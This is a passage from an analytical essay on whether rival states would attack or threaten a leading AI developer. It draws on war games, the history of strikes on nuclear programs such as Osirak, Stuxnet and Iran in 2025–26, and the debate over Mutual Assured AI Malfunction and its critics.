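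RAND describes its results as "initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of the game". Its published summary leaves out how many times people played, who they were and how often anyone attacked. Readers therefore can't use it to judge how likely a preventive attack would be, though Breakwater's questions are the right ones for this subject.

In an older game, Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and technology companies. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games played over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Cyberattacks were common, especially for spying. Companies usually ended up racing, and often told governments that safety came first while neglecting it internally.

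These games show that people playing a lagging government do consider attacking the leader, and sometimes do it, which makes the threat harder to dismiss as purely theoretical. But the lessons come from what facilitators remembered and thought important, and a military strike is easier to remember than a year in which nobody attacked. Players also know the game is about AI risk, and starting a war makes it more interesting and has no real consequences for them.

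The formal models may miss a factor that came up unplanned in a separate tabletop exercise about advanced AI. In the game, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centers that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to the computing power that remained. A leader's ability to rebuild its lead after an attack might therefore depend on who received the next chips. An attack that destroyed both sides' machines could give the lead to whichever state controlled the chip supply.

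Two other sets of RAND exercises concern the side that suffers or fears an attack. The *Infinite Potential* report on societal warfare describes seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, acted as US policymakers. In the scenario, China used an information campaign to exploit Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The scenario's designers scripted these attacks, so the games are not evidence that China would choose to make them.

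The players' difficulties are more informative. They struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, because domestic protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks had become hard to tell apart. This supports the view that threats of retaliation do little to deter deniable attacks. The players also found that the hostile messages worked mainly because people already distrusted the government and AI companies. A leader could therefore face saboteurs at home whom a foreign rival had only encouraged.

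A second RAND report with the main title *Infinite Potential* covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants again advised the US president, discussing courses of action that their staffs had presented. The runs can show how American advisers reason about a crisis, including which options they reject, but not how leaders in Beijing would reason. A ready-made list of options may also lead players toward moves they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

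Small numbers of runs add to these problems. If a game ran seven times and nobody attacked, the true chance of an attack in each run could still be as high as 35 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 43 runs without an attack, it could still be about 7 percent. Both figures assume that the runs are independent and that players behave as governments would. The second assumption is much harder to believe. League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they warn that few runs and many uncontrolled variables are normal in such work.

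Former officials are probably better than students at spotting which moves a government could make, because they know which agencies would object and how long an order would take to carry out. But in a war game they don't risk losing their own cities if they choose badly. War games are therefore more useful for finding ways an attack could come about than for estimating how often one would.

### A lead, a safety choice and sabotage together

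None of the controlled studies described here combines a lead, a choice about safety and the possibility of attack. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, players could get ahead and choose how safe to be, but they couldn't attack. The laboratory tournaments and the sports allowed attacks but offered no choice about safety. Intelligence Rising includes all three, but nobody varied one of them while holding the others fixed.

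A fairly small change to the online race could combine them. The experimenter would randomly give one player a head start, so that the lead didn't depend on earlier recklessness, and would let the other player pay to push the leader back. A setback would also have to hurt both players, as a serious AI disaster would.

Under the rules of the race, a leader facing a rival that always plays Unsafe loses half a step of its lead each time it plays Safe, so one extra step of lead allows two more Safe rounds. In a nine-round race, a leader with a two-step head start can play Safe three times and still win. If an attack takes away one step, the leader can play Safe only once. With a six-step head start, it can play Safe in all nine rounds and still win, even after losing a step to an attack.

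Some groups would play with the option to attack and others without it. If leaders with a six-step lead played Safe less often when an attack was possible, even in races where none came, fear would be making them give up a safety margin that an attack couldn't remove. If they played Safe just as often, the large lead would have protected their safety work, as expected from the arithmetic. A third group could face attacks only while the leader kept playing Unsafe, to test whether a threat can make a leader slow down.

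## What attacks on nuclear programs did to their pace

Governments have tried to stop each other's nuclear weapons programs since the Second World War, using bombers, commandos, a computer worm and many threats. An atomic bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Enriched uranium now usually comes from centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the part that can sustain an explosion. An attack on reactors or centrifuges may delay a program, but the targeted government may also respond by working harder, hiding the work or pausing it.

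### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. This four-year lead is the closest historical case to a large lead in AI.

American work did slow down after the war, but because of demobilization and technical trouble, not because anyone had decided to give up part of the lead for safety. Many scientists left the Los Alamos laboratory, and in 1946 engineers shut down one of the three plutonium reactors to preserve it. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982), counts nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, all of them in pieces that took a large team about two days to put together.

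The United States tried to turn its nuclear lead into a safer arrangement. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an international authority would have taken control of dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would then have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first. The United States kept making bombs during the talks and tested two at Bikini Atoll that July.

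The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear lead would last. In September 1949, about three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government that had planned a pause around that date would have expected its lead to last nearly four years longer than it did.

The Soviet Union had good reason to want the American program stopped, but it didn't attack. Its bombers couldn't reach the American plants and return, and an attack would have meant war with the only state that had atomic bombs. It responded to the visible American lead by stealing secrets and racing to build its own bomb, while its army's ability to threaten Western Europe gave it some protection. Stalin made the program a top priority within weeks of Hiroshima. Soviet spies inside the American project included the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on the design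 of the plutonium bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two.

Some Americans wanted to attack while the monopoly lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly state's atomic program before it became dangerous. The military doubted that such an attack would work. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect the attacks to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

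Calls for preventive war grew louder after the US nuclear monopoly ended. In NSC-68, the main strategy paper of 1950, officials rejected the idea because they doubted that an attack would force the Soviet Union to give in and thought many Americans would find it repugnant. That August, the Navy secretary publicly proposed a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned his speech.

Burdette and Demelash expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to be more tempted to attack than a state trying to prevent that monopoly. The American government resisted that temptation when it had a nuclear monopoly, but partly because it had few bombs and expected them to fail. A state with AGI might have more confidence in its weapons.

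### China's first bomb

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the discussions from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would help limit the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American planners also looked at air strikes and at sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

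A 1964 State Department study advised against attacking China's nuclear facilities. It found that a small Chinese arsenal would change the military balance very little, that an attack would at best delay the program, and that the United States might not know where all the facilities were. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.

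American officials were right to distrust their information about China's nuclear program. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the bomb that China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium from a plant they thought was unfinished. An attack on the suspected plutonium site might not have delayed the first bomb.

Chinese leaders knew they might be attacked. In mid-September a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai considered whether to test as soon as possible or wait until China had built a second set of nuclear facilities deep in the interior. Mao Zedong chose the early test, reasoning that a bomb was for frightening people and might as well go off soon. China built the inland facilities too. The threat seems to have sped up the test and driven later work into hiding. Mao's choice resembles that of an AI leader that skips a pause because it needs only a few more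 months of work to be safe from attack.

### Osirak and what Iraq did next

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. The raid achieved Israel's stated aim of removing the reactor before it started up. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* suggests that it may still have failed in the broader strategic goal of making Israel safer in the long run.

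In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced that program onto a slower and harder technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said in 2003 that the program had grown from 400 people to 7,000 after the raid. Hamza is a disputed witness, but other Iraqi accounts also describe a large expansion.

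Critics of the raid add that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had tried. The main reply is that Saddam Hussein already wanted a bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki, in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), use captured Iraqi records to show that he had talked since the late 1970s about how nuclear weapons would help him fight Israel. On this view, he would have started a weapons program even without the raid, which at least removed one possible source of plutonium. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is strongest on how the program changed after 1981, but it can't show what Saddam would have ordered if the reactor had survived.

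Whether such an attack causes any net delay depends on how much faster the target works afterward. Suppose a program needs *R* more months at its present pace, and the attack adds *D* months of work at that pace. If the government then works *k* times as fast, the program needs

(*R* + *D*)/*k* months,

so the attack delays it only if *k* is less than 1 + *D*/*R*. With twelve months to go and eight added, the target cancels the delay by working two thirds faster.

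A leader that is already racing probably can't speed up after an attack. But one that has been working at half speed for safety could double its pace and finish in ten months instead of twelve. Attacking a careful AI developer could therefore bring dangerous systems sooner, while attacking a reckless one would probably delay them.

### Iran's halt in 2003

Iran may have paused its nuclear weapons program under threat. In a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted the program in the fall of 2003. They meant weapon design and secret enrichment, not the enrichment Iran had declared as civilian. They were moderately confident that Iran hadn't restarted the program by mid-2007.

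The agencies attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after Iran's secret nuclear work was exposed. An exile group had revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. But the United States had also invaded Iraq in March 2003, and by that fall it had troops on both sides of Iran, in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some people therefore credit fear of an invasion. A third explanation is that the Iraq war removed Saddam Hussein, the enemy against whom Iran had most wanted a bomb. The timing fits all three explanations, and they could all have contributed.

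The extent of the halt is also in dispute. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that it covered the whole weapons program. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 and had continued some activities until 2009. Critics of the 2007 estimate cite Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018 as evidence that Iran broke up the program and moved parts of it to places where outsiders wouldn't look.

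Iran's declared enrichment stopped for only part of that time. Iran suspended it under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany in October 2003, resumed it in 2006, and had installed almost 9,000 centrifuges by late 2009. Enriching uranium was the slowest part of getting a bomb, so Iran was much closer to one in 2009 than in 2003, even if it did no work on weapon design. An AI leader that paused but kept buying chips would be in a similar position.

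### A thousand centrifuges

The worm Stuxnet damaged the Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in December 2010 that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 machines, or roughly 11 percent of those installed. IAEA cameras recorded Iranian workers replacing broken machines, a job the workers largely finished within about six months.

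A plant that loses 11 percent of its output for six months loses about two thirds of a month of production. Yet David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that internal US government estimates put the delay from the Stuxnet worm at 18 months to two years. That estimate might include growth Iran would have achieved if its engineers had trusted their equipment. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), doubts that the delay was large, because Iran's enrichment capacity rose during the attacks. Either way, the damage was temporary, and the worm lost much of its value once Iran knew about it.

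Iran moved to hide and escalate its nuclear work after later sabotage at Natanz. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building in July 2020, Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. Within days of another explosion that cut the plant's power in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above any level it had reached before. Iran presented the higher enrichment as its answer to the attack, but the sabotage was not the only cause, since Iran had already been exceeding the limits of its 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States had left in 2018.

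### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Israel began bombing on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reports that the United States attacked again after a truce in April and a memorandum in June.

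Before the first strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterward they put the time at nine months to a year, according to Reuters reporting in Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran's nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*. The bombing of three major sites therefore added about six months. The estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of the second war. The United States had mostly avoided nuclear sites in that war, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), so the unchanged estimate doesn't show that bombing them further would be useless.

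The delay was small partly because the uranium seems to have survived. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work of enriching it to 90 percent, the level used in weapons. A government with a stockpile enriched to 60 percent therefore needs only a small number of centrifuges to reach 90 percent.

These estimates count from the moment Iran decides to build a weapon. If Iran had made that decision in June 2025 and worked steadily since, it would have been close to finishing by May 2026, and the estimate should have fallen. It didn't, so either Iran had stopped or it was working where American intelligence couldn't see.

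There is decent evidence that Iran's nuclear work stopped at the bombed sites. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of them since June 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had written much the same to Congress earlier that year, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). But the agency relied on satellite images. Its inspectors had not entered the enrichment plants for more than a year, and nobody outside Iran knew for certain where the uranium was.

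Iran may have moved its work elsewhere. Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about two kilometers from Natanz, draws the most suspicion. Iran began digging there in 2020, the year of the explosion at the assembly building. *What is Pickaxe Mountain* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believes Iran has stored uranium and advanced centrifuges there. Satellite images from 2026 show more traffic on the roads around the site than ever, but they neither confirm nor rule out centrifuges inside, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). Iran denies any nuclear activity at the site and hasn't answered the IAEA's request for access.

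Inspectors lost much of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program because of the bombing. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started, and in November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where it was. Metro Vaartha's *ഇറാൻ ആണവപദ്ധതിയിൽ ആശങ്കയുമായി യുഎൻ* (2026) reports that Iran now says talks about inspections can't resume while the United States threatens more strikes.

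Eisenstadt, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, had predicted that Iran would try to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried facilities, so its attackers might have to keep striking for months or years. His prediction about hiding is plausible but unconfirmed, while the one about repeated strikes has held up better, since President Trump was still threatening new strikes seventeen months after the first.

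In late November 2026, Trump said he would hit Pickaxe Mountain if he attacked Iran again, though he also said the United States had seen no real activity there (Rai, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, 2026). If an idle site is as likely to be bombed as a busy one, Iran gains little protection by leaving it idle. Iran had apparently left its damaged plants alone before the second war, but that didn't prevent the war, though the American government gave other reasons for fighting, including Iran's missiles. In July, US analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026).

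### When states attack, and whom

Attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, but Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen since 1941. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which covers the years up to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) also include cases where a state seriously considered an attack, such as the American discussions about China. They find that a state is more likely to attack or consider attacking if it has already fought the other state, if the two have very different foreign policies, or if the state seeking the bomb is highly autocratic.

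Another team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for past violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict very probably matters, but the size of its effect is unclear. Rerunning the code doesn't test the hardest judgment in the data, whether officials who discussed an attack were serious about it.

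The United States and China fought in Korea and have very different foreign policies today. But the third condition fits an American attack on a Chinese AI project better than a Chinese attack on an American one.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation doesn't deter attackers, who accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. That is worrying for an AI leader that relies on threats of retaliation. However, most of the targets were still trying to get nuclear weapons, so they couldn't use them to retaliate, as the United States and China both could.

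Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* finds that attacks on nuclear programs vary in how much delay they cause. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* says that a limited attack may halt a program for a time, but that a technically advanced target may respond by intensifying its work or moving it underground. The attacker may then feel safer than it is. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria, which had depended on North Korean help, never rebuilt it. Iran, which could make its own centrifuges, recovered repeatedly. An AI leader would have far more skill and money than Syria did.

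In most of these cases, though, the target was weaker than its attacker. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran without fearing defeat. A rival behind in AI would be attacking a state that might be stronger than it and would be growing stronger still. The nuclear record therefore helps show how much attacks delay a program and how targets respond, but it provides little evidence about whether a weaker rival would dare to attack a leader. The Soviet Union did not try to attack the American program during the US nuclear monopoly, the one case of a long and undoubted lead.

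The closest case to an attack on a leader took place in Norway during World War II. The Allies feared that Germany was ahead in the race to build an atomic bomb, and in February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant, which made heavy water for German reactor experiments. The plant was working again within months. American aircraft bombed it that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water in February 1944. Germany turned out to be far behind the Allies, and because the two sides were already at war, the attacks didn't risk starting one.

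### Replacing centrifuges and replacing chips

Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet because it made its own centrifuges and could replace the damaged ones. The 2025 bombing hit both enrichment plants and workshops that made centrifuge parts, and sixteen months later inspectors had still seen no repairs. Machines are slow to replace when an attack also destroys the means of making them.

An American AI leader buys its chips, mostly from factories in Taiwan, and would have to wait for new ones like other buyers. New buildings and power equipment take time too, and large transformers can take two years or more to arrive. But the leader could switch chips from serving customers to research, whereas Iran had no comparable reserve of working enrichment plants.

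The effect of losing chips also depends on how closely research speed follows computing power. Parrack's estimate implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If the same relationship holds for losses, the leader would fall eight months behind its plans only after outages of the following lengths:

| Computing power lost | Research speed left | Outage needed to lose eight months |
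|---|---|---|
| 11% (the share of centrifuges lost to Stuxnet) | 94% | Almost 12 years |
| 50% | 71% | 27 months |
| 90% | 32% | 12 months |
| All | None | 8 months |

These figures assume that the remaining chips can do the same work. But a very large training run may need one huge cluster, and losing it could do more harm than its share of the chips suggests.

A trained model is more like Iran's enriched uranium than like its centrifuges, because it stores work already done. Iran has only one stockpile, but the leader can cheaply copy the model's weights to several places in advance. After an attack on its data centers, the leader could still run the model on whatever chips remained.

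To cause an eight-month setback by destroying chips, a rival would therefore have to keep most of the leader's computing power disabled for about a year. Iran's attackers could return whenever they thought Iran was rebuilding, because they had wrecked its air defenses, but a weaker rival of the United States couldn't count on being able to attack again.

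## The argument that a threat of sabotage could force a pause

A rival that can't keep a leader's data centers disabled for a year may still be able to threaten enough damage to make the leader stop. If the threat works, the rival avoids the risks of an attack, and the leader keeps its machines and gets time for safety work. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### What would trigger the sabotage

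Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments would have two reasons to fear another state that came close to building superintelligence alone. The state might be able to overpower everyone else if it kept control of its AI, and it would put everyone in danger, including its allies, if it lost control. Either outcome would give other governments a reason to stop the project, so Hendrycks and colleagues predict that they would sabotage it before it was finished.

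The trigger for sabotage is a "bid for unilateral AI dominance". The main example is an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. Today's research, where AI assists human researchers, doesn't count, and neither do data centers that only serve customers.

The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, beginning with covert interference and becoming more open and destructive only if the project continued. A leader that had lost a training run to hackers could still stop before anyone fired a missile, and each step would show that the rival was serious.

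Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default situation because states can already do most of what it requires. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier data centers are huge and hard to hide, that most AI companies have weak security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies can spy on a rival's projects or prepare attacks on them without a new treaty. On this view, a state planning a bid for dominance should already expect sabotage.

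Hendrycks and Schmidt make a more cautious claim in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expect MAIM to "become the default regime" as governments recognize the danger. This claim is easier to defend because a threat can't restrain a leader that hasn't noticed it.

To make the standoff less dangerous, Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend that states discuss which projects they would attack, accept inspections, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. They hope the standoff would hold for "some years", until states can agree on something more stable that they can verify.

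### Stopping a bid and stopping work under way

*Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep someone from starting an action, while *compellence* is meant to make them stop or reverse one. Warning a leader not to let AI take over its research is deterrence if the leader hasn't done so yet, but demanding that it shut down a project already running is compellence.

Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader and costs 10 to attempt, and successful sabotage leaves the leader with nothing. If the rival demands that the leader give up advanced AI altogether, complying also leaves the leader with nothing. If the rival objects only to the bid, the leader can comply and keep an ordinary AI industry worth 30, which successful sabotage would have destroyed. The table shows how high the chance of successful sabotage must be before the leader does better by complying.

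| The rival's demand | Leader hasn't started | Leader has already spent the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Give up all advanced AI | More than 90% | No chance is high enough |
| Give up only the bid | More than 60% | More than 70% |

Compellence is harder than deterrence because the leader can't recover what it has already spent and has to back down in public. The table doesn't include this second difficulty. Both kinds of threat work better if the leader can keep something valuable by complying.

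This partly answers an objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). They argue that the threat may not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence, because halting its AI development would hurt it about as much as being attacked. That is true if the rival demands an end to all AI development. But under MAIM, rivals are supposed to leave ordinary AI alone, and a leader with a large AI industry would have a lot to lose by provoking an attack.

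A threat of sabotage could produce a pause in two ways. The leader could advance up to the forbidden step and wait there, or the rival could demand that the leader stop where it is. The first kind of pause is easier to achieve but comes later, when the leader's systems are already close to doing research by themselves.

### Why sabotage isn't like a nuclear strike

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive the attack, and its counterattack would almost certainly succeed. The weapons are also hard to lose control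 of, and both sides understand all this.

They think AI clearly lacks four of these conditions: the red line, the visibility, the certainty about who attacked, and the shared understanding. They are unsure about the other three. Sabotage might not stop a leader, because it could move its training elsewhere, rebuild a damaged data center or work underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD is mainly a teaching device. Under MAIM, a state attacks a dangerous project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The risk of sabotage can also discourage the leader from making a bid even if the leader wouldn't know who attacked it.

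The reply deals well with the objection about surviving a first strike, but anonymity is a problem if the aim is to make the leader pause. A leader whose training run fails for unknown reasons will probably repair the damage and try again. To get it to pause, the attacker has to tell it what to stop doing and that the attacks will then end, which the attacker can hardly do without revealing its identity.

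Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that China would carry out the threat. In 2018 the United States warned that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might prefer American dominance to nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American warning as evidence that vague threats can work, since no rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But if vague American threats work, they could also deter China from attacking American data centers. China might still consider smaller, covert attacks safe, but those are less likely to make the AI leader stop.

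Wildeford and Delaney also worry that governments, which currently see training an AI as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage, may not change their minds in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. That is plausible, but the norms of nuclear deterrence developed after two cities had been destroyed, and superintelligence may arrive without a comparable warning.

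### Seeing the danger in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the United States and China can't see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 surprised senior American officials, although the US had been watching Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in bursts that end before anyone understands them, and it is spread across many laboratories. A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it, so the rival has good reason to keep all spies out.

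A state that misses a real bid could lose everything, while one that acts on a false alarm could start a war. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival makes a bid in one year out of twenty, and an intelligence agency detects 90 percent of bids but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. About two thirds of its alarms will be false. A leader that has paused would also risk setting off a false alarm, because chips stockpiled for customers can look like preparation for a bid.

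Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right that states would misjudge each other anyway, but a government with prepared attack plans and a doctrine of using them can act on a mistake faster than one without them. MAIM therefore makes stability more likely only if governments also adopt the inspections and regular talks that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

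*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this recommendation is circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. But without inspections, it may not know whether its rival has crossed the red line, so it can't make a believable threat to attack when that happens. It could instead threaten targets that are easy to see, such as ordinary data centers or even assets unrelated to AI. The essay suggests that states would have reason to resist this as blackmail.

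The essay also argues that a recursion is about the latest point at which to draw the line. AI takes over research gradually, so a leader can automate slightly more of it each month without ever doing anything that clearly justifies an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a finished model can gain abilities through more training or better tools. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside.

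Hendrycks and Khoja think red lines can work without being exact, just as laws often require people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word. States could start with a vague line, discuss it often, and use small attacks to show when the other side had gone too far. If waiting for a recursion turned out to be too late, inspections would let states choose an earlier trigger.

MIRI's essay proposes much earlier lines, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Inspectors could see these activities more easily and would have more time to act, so the threat would be easier to enforce. But the leader has already crossed both lines, so the threat would have to make it reverse course (compellence) rather than keep it from starting (deterrence). That demand is harder to accept, because the leader would have to give up machines it had already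 paid for and some of the benefits of ordinary AI.

### Delay, denial and the hair trigger

According to MIRI's essay, the second main weakness is that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Malicious software rarely reaches every machine, and missiles would have to hit many places. A state that believes superintelligence would make it permanently secure might accept the delay and keep going. To stop it, a rival might have to threaten wider punishment, which brings a greater risk of war.

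The essay's author has often seen players in tabletop exercises covertly sabotage each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but he has never seen sabotage halt AI development. If both states lost a third of their research speed, a rival twelve months behind would need eighteen months to catch up. The leader would gain six months, but if sabotage also slowed its safety researchers by a third, they would still get only twelve months' worth of work done. Mutual sabotage enlarges the safety margin only if it slows capability research more than safety research.

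In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the main objections from the RAND commentary he wrote with Rehman and Mueller. They doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also expect the threat to make the leading state hurry, because it can prevent the attack if it reaches superintelligence first. Above all, they fear that each side would watch the other almost obsessively for an undefined moment of danger, which could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

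Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe an attempt at total dominance, and that a state threatening to stop one is defending itself. The danger is the same whichever side is right about who would be to blame, because two governments that both believe they are acting in self-defense can still start a war.

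They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Early attacks would show the state which methods worried its rivals most, and it might choose less dangerous ones. It would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. If it protected itself and refused inspections, its rivals would know that it meant to keep going.

This may be true, but a leader that keeps working behind better defenses hasn't paused. It is also using part of its lead for protection, as expected if the objection to a large safety margin is correct. MAIM could slow the leader's capability research without giving it any reason to do more safety work.

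### What China would have to believe

Oscar Delaney, who wrote the criticism of MAIM with Wildeford, later tried to estimate how likely it was to happen. His analysis for IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that the United States leads and China attacks. It has three steps:

- China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 percent).
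- Given that belief, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these estimates, which are one researcher's judgment, gives about 25 percent for the full sequence. The first two steps have a combined probability of 42 percent, which leaves about a 17 percent chance, not calculated by Delaney, that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. By these estimates, if China carries out its threat, the result is an escalating conflict instead of an agreed pause about two fifths of the time.

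China would have to believe several things before it attacked. It would have to expect superintelligence to come from the present kind of AI, though doubt about this appears to be more common among influential people in China than in the US. It would also have to think that its nuclear weapons wouldn't protect it, and that it couldn't catch up soon after an American breakthrough or steal the resulting models. And it would have to fear American dominance more than American retaliation. A Chinese government that believed only some of this might prefer to build up its own AI industry and spy on the American one.

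Delaney notes that the steps affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The United States may hold back from the start if it expects China to attack and expects that it would then give in. An observer might not recognize this peaceful version of MAIM, because the American government could say it was slowing down out of concern for safety. That explanation would also make the pause easier for American politicians to accept.

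### Reassurance instead of threats

Mazarr thinks MAIM is designed for the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to yield factories and weapons. If so, there may never be a single moment when one state could seize control, and threats to attack at that moment would only add risk.

He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep watching the other and investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Both would make their societies and computing systems better able to survive attacks. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes a normal part of policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*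 (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, and says explicitly that its strategy doesn't restrict the pace of AI progress.

If Mazarr's plan worked, a leader could use its safety margin without fear of attack, but it would also face no outside pressure to do so. Some of his measures could alarm a rival. For example, he suggests hiding and dispersing computing systems, which would protect a leader that has paused but make its pause harder to verify. The plan depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a promise not to attack may last only until either side sees it starting.

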